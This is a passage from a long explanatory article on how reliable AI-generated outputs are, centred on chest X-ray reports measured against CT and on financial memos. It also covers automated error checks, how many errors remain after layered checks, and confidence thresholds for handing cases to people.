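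| Nodule or mass in the lung | 112 | 23 | 41 | 1–30 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 | 65 | 52–65 |
| Fluid around the heart | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Miliary nodules | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung | 9 | 7 | 7 | 0–5 |
| Aortic aneurysm | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Free air in the abdomen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIRead's 5.3% looks less reassuring when its reports are compared with CT. The reports left out a nodule or mass in 71 patients, 15% of the total. Many of these nodules and masses were probably invisible on the X-ray, so the readers had no reason to object. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical value*, a study of an early version of AIRead, used radiologists' annotations of the X-rays as its reference standard. That standard cannot include disease the annotators didn't see.

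AIRead also raised more false alarms than the radiologists. It reported an opacity in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none, while the radiologists did so in 33. Its sensitivity for opacities was 17 percentage points higher than theirs, but its specificity was 14 points lower, so much of its advantage on this finding could come from a lower threshold for reporting one rather than from better reading. The evidence of better reading is stronger for fluid around the lungs, where AIRead's sensitivity was 25 points higher and its specificity only 5 points lower.

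### How far the Seoul result carries

The study compares AIRead with reports that radiologists at one hospital wrote under unusual conditions. The radiologists' rate of unacceptable misses was 13.9%, well above the 2% to 5% that seemed a fair estimate of disagreement in ordinary work. One reason may be that all the patients were ill enough for a doctor to order a CT scan, so their X-rays were harder to read than average.

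Trainees wrote most of the reports until February 2024, when a national strike by junior doctors left the emergency department to fully qualified specialists, who covered it on top of their normal duties. Lim and colleagues warn that this workload may have lowered the specialists' performance. The rate of 3b ratings was 13.3% for the trainees' reports and 15.8% for the specialists'. The strike may explain why specialists did no better than trainees, but it cannot explain the trainees' high rate in the years before it. The trainees' inexperience does not explain the overall result either, because AIRead did better than both groups.

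The length of the reports probably matters more. Korean radiologists write concisely, and the median report here had five words, the length of "Pneumonia in right lower lung". A radiologist may notice that a feverish patient's heart is slightly enlarged and leave it out as irrelevant, which the software then counts as a miss. That could explain why the radiologists' reports mentioned only 16 of 75 enlarged hearts. AIRead might have a smaller advantage, or none, in countries where radiologists write longer reports.

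Report length also weakens the blinding, because readers can guess that a Korean emergency radiologist didn't write a 275-word report with a disclaimer about preliminary interpretation. AIRead's ten-word reports look the most like the hospital's own, perhaps because its training data included reports from Korean hospitals.

The study's two senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, where one is chief technical officer and the other medical director. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no connection to the company, controlled the data and did the analysis. This guards against bias in the calculations, but not necessarily in the choice of models to compare with AIRead. For example, the study used the smallest version of MedGemma because a larger one was not yet available. AIRead is for research only, and no regulator has approved it for clinical use.

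ReachMD reports on another study, in which thoracic radiologists found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable across several care settings. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes what appears to be the same research, in which seven radiologists graded another Soombit.ai model. In Seoul, the corresponding figures, which also allow minor edits, were 84.5% for AIRead and 74.3% for radiologists. The two studies differ mainly in the scores for radiologists' reports. In both, the AI was more sensitive and less specific than the radiologists. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace their own.

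### The debate over chest X-rays

Results for one model are a poor guide to another's. According to RSNA, Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who wants "zero hallucination" before AI works alone, compared four generative systems: two agents, a specialised radiology model and a general model. Depending on the system, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations. From several published studies, she estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain a hallucination, which is close to the rates for MAIRA-2 and MedVersa in Seoul but far above AIRead's.

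Hong was also asked to judge the 2025 debate in which Warren Gefter opposed autonomous reading of chest X-rays and Saurabh Jha defended it. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that she thought both men were right. Jha compared the chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine measures and no pathologist checks. For X-rays taken at the bedside, he wants the report to cover only three things: where the patient's lines and tubes are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed. He also argues for removing the radiologist to reduce workload, because a radiologist who has to check every image saves little time by using AI.

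Gefter called fully autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", Nick Klenske reported in the RSNA's daily bulletin. Gefter argued that models lack the reasoning and grasp of context needed for complex cases, and gave the example of a chest X-ray report that mentions an artificial left hip. But he accepts autonomous AI for some narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays, or screening for tuberculosis where the disease is common and there are few doctors.

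Jha and Gefter disagree less than the title of the debate suggests. Jha's three-part report replaces open-ended prose with a few fixed questions, so testers can score the answers almost as they would a classifier's, and Gefter already accepts classifiers for some fixed questions. They still disagree about whether an X-ray is likely to show something nobody asked about. Jha's format would leave out a lung tumour that happened to appear on a bedside X-ray.

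Even Jha's own questions need more evidence to answer. In Seoul, AIRead found seven of nine collapsed lungs, as many as the radiologists did, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Audience members pointed out that chest X-rays now show a huge variety of lines and tubes, and that a model would have to learn the correct position and possible complications of each.

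### CT, MRI and general models

A CT or MRI exam can contain hundreds of images, so a model has far more places to overlook something. In *MRI2Rep*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on liver MRI exams from one American hospital. The model chooses from a short list of lesion types, liver regions and quantities, and software turns its choices into sentences. This prevents it from inventing comparisons with earlier scans, but it can still report lesions that aren't there. In a test on 383 exams, it flagged 76% of those with a lesion and correctly cleared 68% of those without.

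The same study shows how lenient an acceptability rating can be. Two radiologists who did not know the source of each report accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, and 95% and 100% of the originals. But the model scored only 29.4% on F1, a measure that combines the share of reported lesions that are real with the share of real lesions that the model reports. A lesion counted as correct only if its type and location matched. Some of the accepted reports presumably described livers without lesions, which F1 leaves out. Even so, a hospital that looked only at the acceptance rates would greatly overestimate how well the model reports lesions.

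The largest set of results comes from a company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which reports on 237,905 CT and X-ray exams that its radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists, who did not know the source of each finding, rated 91.2% of the AI's draft reports for chest X-rays as free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. For X-rays of bones and the abdomen, 3.7% of drafts and 6.5% of original reports contained a clinically significant error. The company gives no percentages for CT but says the drafts' error rates were comparable to or lower than those of the original reports.

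These are among the best published figures for generated reports, and they support the Seoul study's finding that a specialised model can make fewer errors than busy radiologists. Mosaic's main measure is weaker evidence because it ignores findings that the AI missed. It counts the findings that the AI added and experts confirmed, as a percentage of those the radiologists reported, and averages about 40% for CT. If radiologists had reported 100 fractures and the AI found 40 others, the rate would be 40%, even if the AI had missed 30 of the original 100. The panels also reviewed only cases in which the AI, the radiologist or both had flagged something, so a tumour that both overlooked does not count as an error for either.

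General models, which most people use as chatbots, have improved quickly on hard cases. When researchers at Ashoka University in India first ran Radiology's Last Exam in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of its 50 difficult cases, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). It recognised an inflamed appendix that GPT-5 had mistaken for another bowel problem. Its lead over the trainees was only three cases, and with 50 cases the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

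These scores are now out of date. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best model's accuracy was close to that of radiologists on the second version of the exam, which had 200 cases, but that the models did worse when the scoring penalised confident mistakes.

On other material, AI models still score well below specialists. In *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026), specialists correctly answered 91.5% of 106 multiple-choice questions about brain and spine images, while Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, correctly answered about 70% and 68%. The researchers also ran the models repeatedly and warn that a steady average does not make individual answers reliable, because a model can score 70% twice and get different questions wrong each time.

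Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading AI systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature chosen to mislead a reader who relies on familiar patterns. They conclude that the systems stop reading an image after the first finding. Radiologists also make this error, which they call satisfaction of search. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, the results show a weakness but can't be used to estimate the error rate in everyday work.

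### Reading images and handling text

Puttkammer and colleagues tested a model that handled only text. It received a report that a radiologist had already written, chose from 150 templates, and copied the content into the right fields, so it did not have to find anything in an image. The trainees who corrected the output counted any content that the original report did not support, and found it in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). That definition is broader than the one used in Seoul, yet four of the five models there had higher hallucination rates, of 5.4% or more.

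This difference is to be expected, because a written report already states the findings. The model only has to move them to the right place, and a checker can compare the two texts line by line. The more common failure was to leave something out. Missing content was the main error in 31 of the 50 X-ray reports and 32 of the 50 CT reports with the lowest similarity scores. The model picked a suitable template for 82% of reports, but for only 54% of those that covered several parts of the body. The trainees corrected only reports with a suitable template, so the rates of 1.0% and 1.5% do not cover the others.

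Puttkammer and colleagues then processed more than two million archived reports with nobody approving the output. This unsupervised use was fairly safe because the structured copies serve research and quality control, and the original reports remain in the archive. The result doesn't show whether the model could read the scans, since even a perfect structured copy would omit a tumour that the radiologist had missed.

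### Rare and dangerous findings

Miliary nodules are spots the size of millet seeds scattered through both lungs, and can be a sign of tuberculosis that has spread through the blood. Ten of the 478 patients in Seoul had them on CT, but neither the radiologists nor any of the five models reported them. Lim and colleagues point out that X-rays often cannot show such small nodules, so this may be a limit of X-rays rather than of AI. Either way, the patient is in the same danger if a doctor takes a clear report as proof of healthy lungs.

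An average hides such a failure because it mostly reflects common findings. Across all 15 abnormalities in the Seoul study, CT showed 889 findings, and AIRead's reports contained 494 of them, an overall sensitivity of 56%. Lung opacities and fluid around the lungs made up more than half of the 889. If AIRead had missed all nine collapsed lungs instead of two, its overall sensitivity would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would not notice that the system could no longer detect collapsed lungs, which are an emergency.

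Training can make the problem worse. A generative model learns which words are likely, and in most reports those words describe a normal chest or a common illness. The model is therefore less likely to mention a condition that was rare in its training data. The liver model's F1 was highest for cysts, which are usually harmless, at 51.7%, and lowest for lesions with a bright rim, a pattern that can indicate cancer, at 11.3%. The pooled score of 29.4% doesn't show how poorly the model did on the lesions that matter most to patients.

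Further training on local images can improve a model's detection of a specific finding. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, reports that it raised a model's sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8% by training it on more than 150,000 of its own exams, with a modest loss of specificity. The company does not name the reference standard in its announcement, so these figures are not comparable with the 37% that AIRead achieved against CT. But the size of the change suggests that a hospital cannot rely on a sensitivity measured elsewhere.

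The remedy is to set a separate limit for each dangerous finding and to test each with enough cases. The ten patients with miliary nodules are enough to show that the models' sensitivity is poor, and very unlikely to be above 31%, but the single patient with free air in the abdomen, often a sign of a perforated bowel, provides almost no evidence of their sensitivity to that finding. To establish a sensitivity of at least 95%, testers need 59 cases without a miss. For a rare condition, they will usually have to search hospital archives for patients whose CT scans confirmed it.

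Even then, testers can only measure errors on the findings they thought to list. The Seoul list did not include broken ribs or misplaced feeding tubes, which a radiologist would report if they saw them.

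## Automatic checks before an output is released

Testing shows how often a system makes errors, but it doesn't stop them from reaching a reader. Software between the model and the reader can stop some errors by correcting an output, blocking it or passing it to a person. Fixed rules should run first because they need little computing power and give the same answer every time. A second language model can then judge the claims that the rules don't settle.

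### The order of checks on a memo

Listed US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that tags each figure with its meaning, period and unit. The software first looks up the memo's figures among these tags, then recalculates growth rates and totals in ordinary code. For example, if Home Depot's net sales rose 14.1% to $39.7 billion, they must have been about $34.8 billion a year earlier, and the software can compare that with the tagged figure. A rule that no product line's sales can exceed the company's total sales would have stopped the three impossible figures in the Home Depot memo.

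The system next checks periods and units, then requires a source passage for every claim. Finally, a second model judges whether each passage supports its claim.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match with tagged data | A wrong revenue or profit figure | Errors in untagged figures, invented reasons for a change |
| Recalculation | A wrong growth rate, parts that exceed the total | A wrong figure that fits the other figures |
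| Period and unit | A full-year figure under a quarterly heading, $150 instead of $150 million | A figure from the wrong row for the right period |
| Source passage | A claim with nothing behind it | A real passage that doesn't support the claim, omissions |
| Second model | A passage that contradicts the claim, an invented cause | A misreading that both models share |

Suppose a memo attributes a 20% rise in profit to strong demand, when the rise came from selling a building. The 20% is correct, so the claim passes every numerical check. The model that wrote the memo can also attach a real passage about strong demand from elsewhere in the filing. Only the second model is likely to detect that the passage is not about profit. A mismatch between the memo and the filing's tags does not always mean that the memo is wrong, because tagging errors remain common in filings, according to Panda.

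Word overlap with the source is a poor test of whether the source supports an answer. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, analysed 15,443 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers to questions about company filings and measured the share of each answer's three-word sequences that also appeared in the source. The median was 55% for correct answers and 34% for hallucinated ones, but a quarter of the correct answers scored 15% or less, mostly because they paraphrased. When the researchers instead made hallucinations by editing correct answers, the averages were 32% for correct answers and 27% for hallucinated ones, because an edit such as changing one digit leaves nearly all the words in place.

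### Rules and models on the same accounts

FinVerBench, Panda's benchmark, tests whether a checker can find inconsistent figures in company accounts, which is easier than checking a memo in free prose. Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies and changed one figure at a time by between 0.5% and 20%. A program then applied 15 accounting rules, such as the rule that assets must equal liabilities plus equity. It found 52.8% of the 1,942 planted errors. It raised no false alarms on the 43 original sets because Panda chose only rules that hold exactly in them.

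The program caught every mismatch between two statements but only 14% of the inconsistencies between years. Extending it to 30 rules raised detection to 100%, but false alarms also rose to 100%. The test statements were simplified and left out some lines, so several added rules flagged correct accounts as wrong. One rule equated capital expenditure with all the cash spent on investing, although companies also spend cash on acquisitions. When the program ignored differences below 1% to allow for rounding, it found only 38.6% of the errors.

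Panda also gave 14 language models a smaller set of 62 faulty and 43 correct statements, with a checklist of relationships to verify.

| Checker | Faulty statements flagged | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four others | 100% | 100% |

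Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to a flaw in the test. Some planted errors had left odd decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise in whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model found 79% of the errors. It still raised no false alarms, but the test included only 43 correct statements, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

The other models mostly did the arithmetic correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that the company reported current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was in assets that the simplified statement did not list. Panda found the same kind of mistake in 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, and thinks the checklist made it more likely. A different prompt might therefore help, but the result shows that a firm has to test its checker,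 including the prompt, as carefully as the model that writes the memos. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two of the four sets of memos that Luo and colleagues studied, and as checkers with this prompt they could not tell correct accounts from faulty ones.

### Which hallucinations a second model misses

An average detection rate can hide the errors that matter most. Chen, Zhu and Wang had a model generate hallucinated answers in nine categories, confirmed them with a separate check, and then asked a language model to judge each answer. Across all categories, the judging model missed about 22% of the 3,654 hallucinations.

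| Type of hallucination | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Invented regulatory content | 5% |
| Wrong number | 7% |
| Wrong date or period | 11% |
| Wrong company or person | 18% |
| Unsupported inference | 26% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38% |
| General, modelled on the benchmark PHANTOM | 47% |

The judge did well on numbers and dates, which the earlier checks already cover. However, it missed more than a third of the reasoning errors, for which it is the only safeguard. It did worst on the general category, which imitates the hallucinations in PHANTOM, the benchmark that supplied the questions. Surprisingly, answers that departed further from the truth were harder to catch than small edits in most categories. The misses also clustered by question. For 80 of the 454 questions the judge caught every hallucination, and for four it missed every one.

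The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its totals imply a rate of roughly 3%, based on only about 430 correct answers. It also reports that an improved detector raised accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. The higher figure is a poor guide to live use because the improved detector compares each answer with the correct one, which a live system doesn't have. About 89% of the test answers were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every answer would have been about 89% accurate.

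Some detectors work without a source document. The detector in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, combines how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question ten times with the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

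In tests on summarising invented financial texts full of similar names and figures, the repeated answers all had the same meaning in 99% of the hallucinated cases. The best of 13 detection methods scored 0.75 on this task with GPT-5.4, and nine of the others scored between 0.41 and 0.56. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 15% instead of 5% barely improved detection. Results were better on some other tasks, such as 0.81 for reading handwritten cheques, but no method was best on every task. When a model is consistently and confidently wrong, its consistency and confidence provide little evidence of the error, so a firm that has the filing should check the output against it.

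### Checking an image report

An X-ray comes with no tagged table, but software can check what the model received. If the model received no earlier image, a simple rule can block "unchanged since March". Another can block a measurement in centimetres that a single X-ray cannot support. Rules like these could stop most of the hallucinations that Lim and colleagues counted in Seoul, because their count included only content of this kind.

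The next step is to compare the report with the output of a separate image classifier. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker called RAD-LINTER that does this. A classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings, and a small language model flags any conflict with the report, such as a high score for fluid around the lungs when the report reads "no effusion". To test it, the researchers paired real reports with scores from other patients so that half of the 524 pairs agreed and half conflicted. RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of the conflicting pairs and 0.6% of the matching ones. A checker that used keyword rules flagged 85.5% of the conflicting pairs and 24.4% of the matching ones, and had particular trouble with uncertain wording such as "possible effusion".

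These rates measure agreement with the classifier, which may be wrong. If the classifier and the report both miss a tumour, the check won't flag the error. Three-quarters of the test groups concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis (a partly deflated lung), and the test used only clearly high or low scores for the finding in question. On a second set, which included reports that two automatic methods had labelled differently, RAD-LINTER judged 93.4% of pairs correctly, down from 98.5% on the first set.

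Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026), in *CheXPoT*, went further and had software edit the report to remove findings that a classifier did not support. They applied it to drafts that MedGemma, one of the models in the Seoul study, had written for 4,145 X-rays. The share of reported labels that were correct rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, for less than a cent per report. But the software also removed correct findings. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 101 of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The original drafts mentioned it in 32 of these and the edited drafts in only 15, while false reports of a collapsed lung fell from roughly 340 to fewer than 30. This trade-off might be acceptable if a radiologist reads every image anyway. Without a radiologist, nobody would know that a finding had been removed, so the software should flag doubtful findings instead of removing them.

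Neither method checks the side of the body directly. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists wrong sides and wrong measurements among the documented errors of these systems, and a score for "collapsed lung" does not show which lung. A checker therefore needs to locate the finding. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025), Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues trained a model on real findings and on false ones made by reversing, moving or replacing the real ones. The model distinguished real findings from false ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on four datasets, and marked where each finding should be. The marked areas overlapped only partly with the true ones, which is probably enough to tell left from right in many cases but not to verify a size. Separate software would have to outline the nodule and measure it. The model checks only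 findings that the report mentions, so it cannot detect omissions.

General models without such training were much worse at finding errors. In *CorBenchX*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 26,326 reports, including 7,615 confusions of left and right. Given the image and the report, the best of nine vision-language models, OpenAI's o4-mini, detected errors with 50.6% accuracy. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

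The last check compares a report's findings with its conclusion. It needs only the text, and will catch a report that describes fluid on the left but concludes that there is fluid on the right. Zou and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 detected planted errors in chest X-ray reports with an accuracy of 82.7%, slightly higher than that of trainee radiologists. However, the check misses the error if both parts of the report name the wrong side.

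High detection rates sometimes depend on information a hospital won't have. The automatic method in *HalluCXR* (2026) found 94.3% of the hallucinations people had identified, and 97.6% of its flags were correct. It compares the report with known labels for the image, so it is useful for testing a model before release but not for checking reports on new patients. *ReXTrust* (2024) doesn't need these labels and reached an AUROC of about 0.875, but it uses the internal values of the model that wrote the report, which a buyer of a commercial product may not be able to access.

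### How many errors remain

Suppose that a check catches a share d of the wrong claims, and that the firm corrects them. The error rate per claim falls from p to p × (1 − d), and the share of memos that still contain an error is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^n

If Claude gets 1.28% of claims wrong and errors are independent, about 47% of 50-claim memos contain at least one error. A check that catches 80% of errors lowers the share of memos with an uncaught error to about 12%. To lower it to 1%, the check would have to catch about 98.4% of errors. To meet the 0.36% limit from the invented cost example, it would have to catch 99.4% if every error were harmful.

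No single check described here has caught 98.4% of errors under realistic conditions. Several checks together could catch that many, but only if they miss different errors. The table assumes that each check catches 80% of errors. The right-hand column also assumes that half of the errors one check misses get past all the others.

| Number of checks | Memos with an error, independent misses | Memos with an error, half the misses shared |
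|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6.3% |

If the checks share misses, adding more of them cannot bring the figure below 6.2%. Two models may miss the same error because they misread a table in the same way, or because the same document is missing from the files each was given. In FinVerBench, seven models gave identical verdicts on all 105 statements, so checking one with another would have added nothing. X-ray checks have a more basic limit because they all start from the same image, and adding classifiers will not find miliary nodules that do not show on it.

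Errors that cluster within a memo instead reduce the share of memos that still contain an error after checking. About 41% of Claude's memos contained a refuted claim. If a check with an 80% catch rate caught either all the errors in a memo or none, 8% of memos would still contain an error, rather than 12%.

False alarms limit how much work can go unsupervised. Suppose 1,000 memos contain 50,000 claims, of which 640 are wrong. A check that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct claims will correctly flag 512 claims and wrongly flag 494. If a person reviews every memo with a flag, only about 36% of the memos go out automatically. About 12% of those still contain an error, because the check misses a fifth of all errors. To hold back no more than 5% of the error-free memos, the check could wrongly flag at most about one correct claim in 1,000.

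Deleting the flagged claims would avoid the queue, but it would also remove 494 true statements, some of which may be caveats the reader needs. The firm could instead have the model rewrite the flagged claims. The new sentences can contain new errors, so they have to go through all the checks again, and a model that rewrites until nothing is flagged may end up wording an error in a way the checker misses.

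## When a system should decline and hand over to a person

When an answer is in doubt, a system can abstain and pass the case to a person. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system settles itself, and selective error is the error rate within that share. Selective error can be much lower than the error rate over all cases, provided the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Two streams of cases

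Suppose, using invented figures, that a system reads 1,000 X-rays, gets 100 wrong, and gives a confidence score with each answer. The hospital lets it decide only the cases where its confidence is above a chosen threshold and sends the rest to radiologists, who misread 5% of the cases they receive.

| Confidence required | Cases settled (coverage) | Settled wrongly | Selective error | Passed to radiologists | Errors in both streams |
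|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 100 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 800 (80%) | 30 | 3.8% | 200 | 40 |
| 95% | 600 (60%) | 8 | 1.3% | 400 | 28 |
| 99% | 400 (40%) | 2 | 0.5% | 600 | 32 |
| System not used | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 50 |

The system's error rate on the cases it keeps falls as it keeps fewer of them, but the total number of errors, including the radiologists', is lowest at a threshold of 95%. Raising the threshold to 99% sends another 200 cases to the radiologists, who get 10 of them wrong. The system would have got 6 wrong.

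A hospital choosing a threshold should compare the system with its radiologists on the cases closest to that threshold, because easy cases lower the system's average error without making it any better at the doubtful ones. At a threshold of 80%, the system settles 800 cases with a selective error of 3.8%, lower than the radiologists' 5%. But in the 200 of those cases with a confidence between 80% and 95%, it makes 22 errors, a rate of 11%, and the radiologists would make only 10.

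Two errors remain even at 99% because the system was confident in its wrong answers, and abstention can't remove such errors. When a model detects no sign of a disease, as with the miliary nodules missed in Seoul, nothing lowers its confidence that the lungs are clear.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one is good. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and a declined case score zero. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. This is above zero only if

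q > λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (λ = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is 19 times the reward (λ = 19), it should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. Many exams give no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank (λ = 0), so it is always worth guessing. According to research cited by The Decoder, benchmarks scored this way train models to guess.

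The invented costs used earlier to set an error limit give a much higher λ. In that example, a review cost $50 and prevented an average of $14,000 of harm for each faulty output. Skipping the review therefore saves $50 when the answer is right and causes a net loss of $13,950 when it is wrong. The loss is 279 times the saving, so λ is 279 and the threshold is 279/280, or 99.6%. This is the earlier limit of one error in 280, applied to each case instead of the average.

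That calculation assumes that the reviewer adds no errors. If a radiologist reads the case from scratch, the radiologist can be wrong too, and declining no longer scores zero. Let h be the chance that the radiologist is right and k the cost of the reading, measured in the same points. Handing over then earns h − λ(1 − h) − k, and answering is better if

q > h − k / (1 + λ)

So the system should answer when it is more likely to be right than the radiologist, or only slightly less likely, because answering saves the radiologist's time. With h at 95%, λ at 19 and k at 1, the threshold is a 90% chance of being right. This allowance for the radiologist's time shrinks as errors become more harmful.

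### Radiology's Last Exam 2.0

Both rules need a system that can estimate how likely it is to be right. Radiology's Last Exam 2.0 (2026) tests this on difficult diagnoses. Ashoka University's CRASH Lab developed it as the successor to the exam introduced in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025). According to The Decoder, the new version compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Each model rates its confidence in its diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model 758.

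A different model led on each of the three measures.

| Measure | What it rewards | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct diagnoses, whatever the confidence | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| Confidence-weighted score, the main measure | Correct diagnoses given with high confidence, and few confident errors | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Handover readiness | Reliable answers, high coverage, and passing uncertain cases to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

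Gemini's accuracy was close to the radiologists', but a hospital that looked only at accuracy would overlook how much confident errors lower the models' scores. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine did worst in this respect. Many of them attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

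The main score still mixes coverage with selective error. Each case is worth 10 points, so a reader who answers all 200 with full confidence reaches the radiologists' score by getting about 75% of them right. Another reader could get the same score by answering 99 cases correctly and declining the other 101. The first reader gives about 50 patients a wrong diagnosis, while the second gives none but leaves about half the cases to somebody else. The handover measure is more informative for unsupervised use because it counts reliability and coverage separately before combining them.

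The exam is also more lenient about errors than a hospital could be. A confident error loses only as many points as a confident correct answer gains, so λ is 1 and answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. If gains and losses match at every confidence level, exaggerating confidence can also raise the expected score. A model that is 60% sure would average 2 points by claiming full confidence (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) but only 1 point by claiming half confidence. A scoring rule encourages honest ratings only if the penalty for an error grows faster with confidence than the reward for a correct answer.

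A test must also penalise a system that declines too often, since one that hands over every case is never wrong. In Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which ranks 20 models on clinical cases, a model passes a serious case only if it escalates for a valid serious reason. A model that raises the same alarm for every patient scores zero. Deciding which answers to penalise is hard, though. In a literature review for the latest version, Cortico found that about two-thirds of the answers its earlier scoring had penalised were safe.

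### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Another is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), compared both methods with a score that combines them. Four models answered 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society, and each model answered each case 20 times. The combined score multiplies the share of runs that gave an answer by the average confidence stated for it, so an answer that appears in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 48%.

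The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement over 20 answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

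The most accurate model's stated confidence was almost useless, although the agreement between its repeated answers was more informative than any other model's. Only the combined score did significantly better than guessing for every model. Han and colleagues consider it the most reliable, but for Claude, asking once did slightly better. With 94 cases, such small differences mean little, since even Gemini's 0.83 could be anything from 0.73 to 0.92. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use.

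Calibration was also poor. GPT-5's first stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points, which the combined score reduced to 10. For Claude, the gap fell from 34 points to 19. A hospital therefore can't assume that an answer given with 95% confidence has a 95% chance of being right. It can correct the confidence scores by checking, on its own cases, how often the system is right at each level. But this correction doesn't change how the answers rank, so a score that ranks many wrong answers above right ones will remain a poor basis for deciding when to hand over to a person.

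Repeated answers help only when the errors vary from run to run, and some do. Datta and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 26, 29.5 and 30 points in three runs on the 50 cases of the first Radiology's Last Exam. It must therefore have changed at least some of its diagnoses. But in BNY's tests on invented financial texts, nearly all the hallucinations recurred with the same meaning. Asking 20 times costs about 20 times as much as asking once. Fewer repeats may be enough, because the models' consistency in the ultrasound study hardly changed between 5 answers and 20.

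Some products display their own confidence score beside each answer. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* shows the X-ray model's score staying between 0.80 and 0.82 through a conversation about a broken ankle. The developer then gave the model Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand with a question outside its field, and the score fell to 0.76. The developer presents both results as evidence that the score works, but the answer about the hand was correct, and two examples can't show whether the score falls when the model is wrong. If scores in ordinary cases differ by only a few hundredths, it will be hard to set a threshold for handing over to a person.

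### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods make it possible to use a confidence score that is badly calibrated. They set the threshold from held-out cases, which played no part in training and for which testers know the truth. In the version known as conformal risk control, the hospital first chooses α, the largest share of all cases that the system may settle wrongly. It then tries out thresholds on n held-out cases and counts k, the number that the system would settle wrongly at each one. The chosen threshold is the lowest for which

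(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

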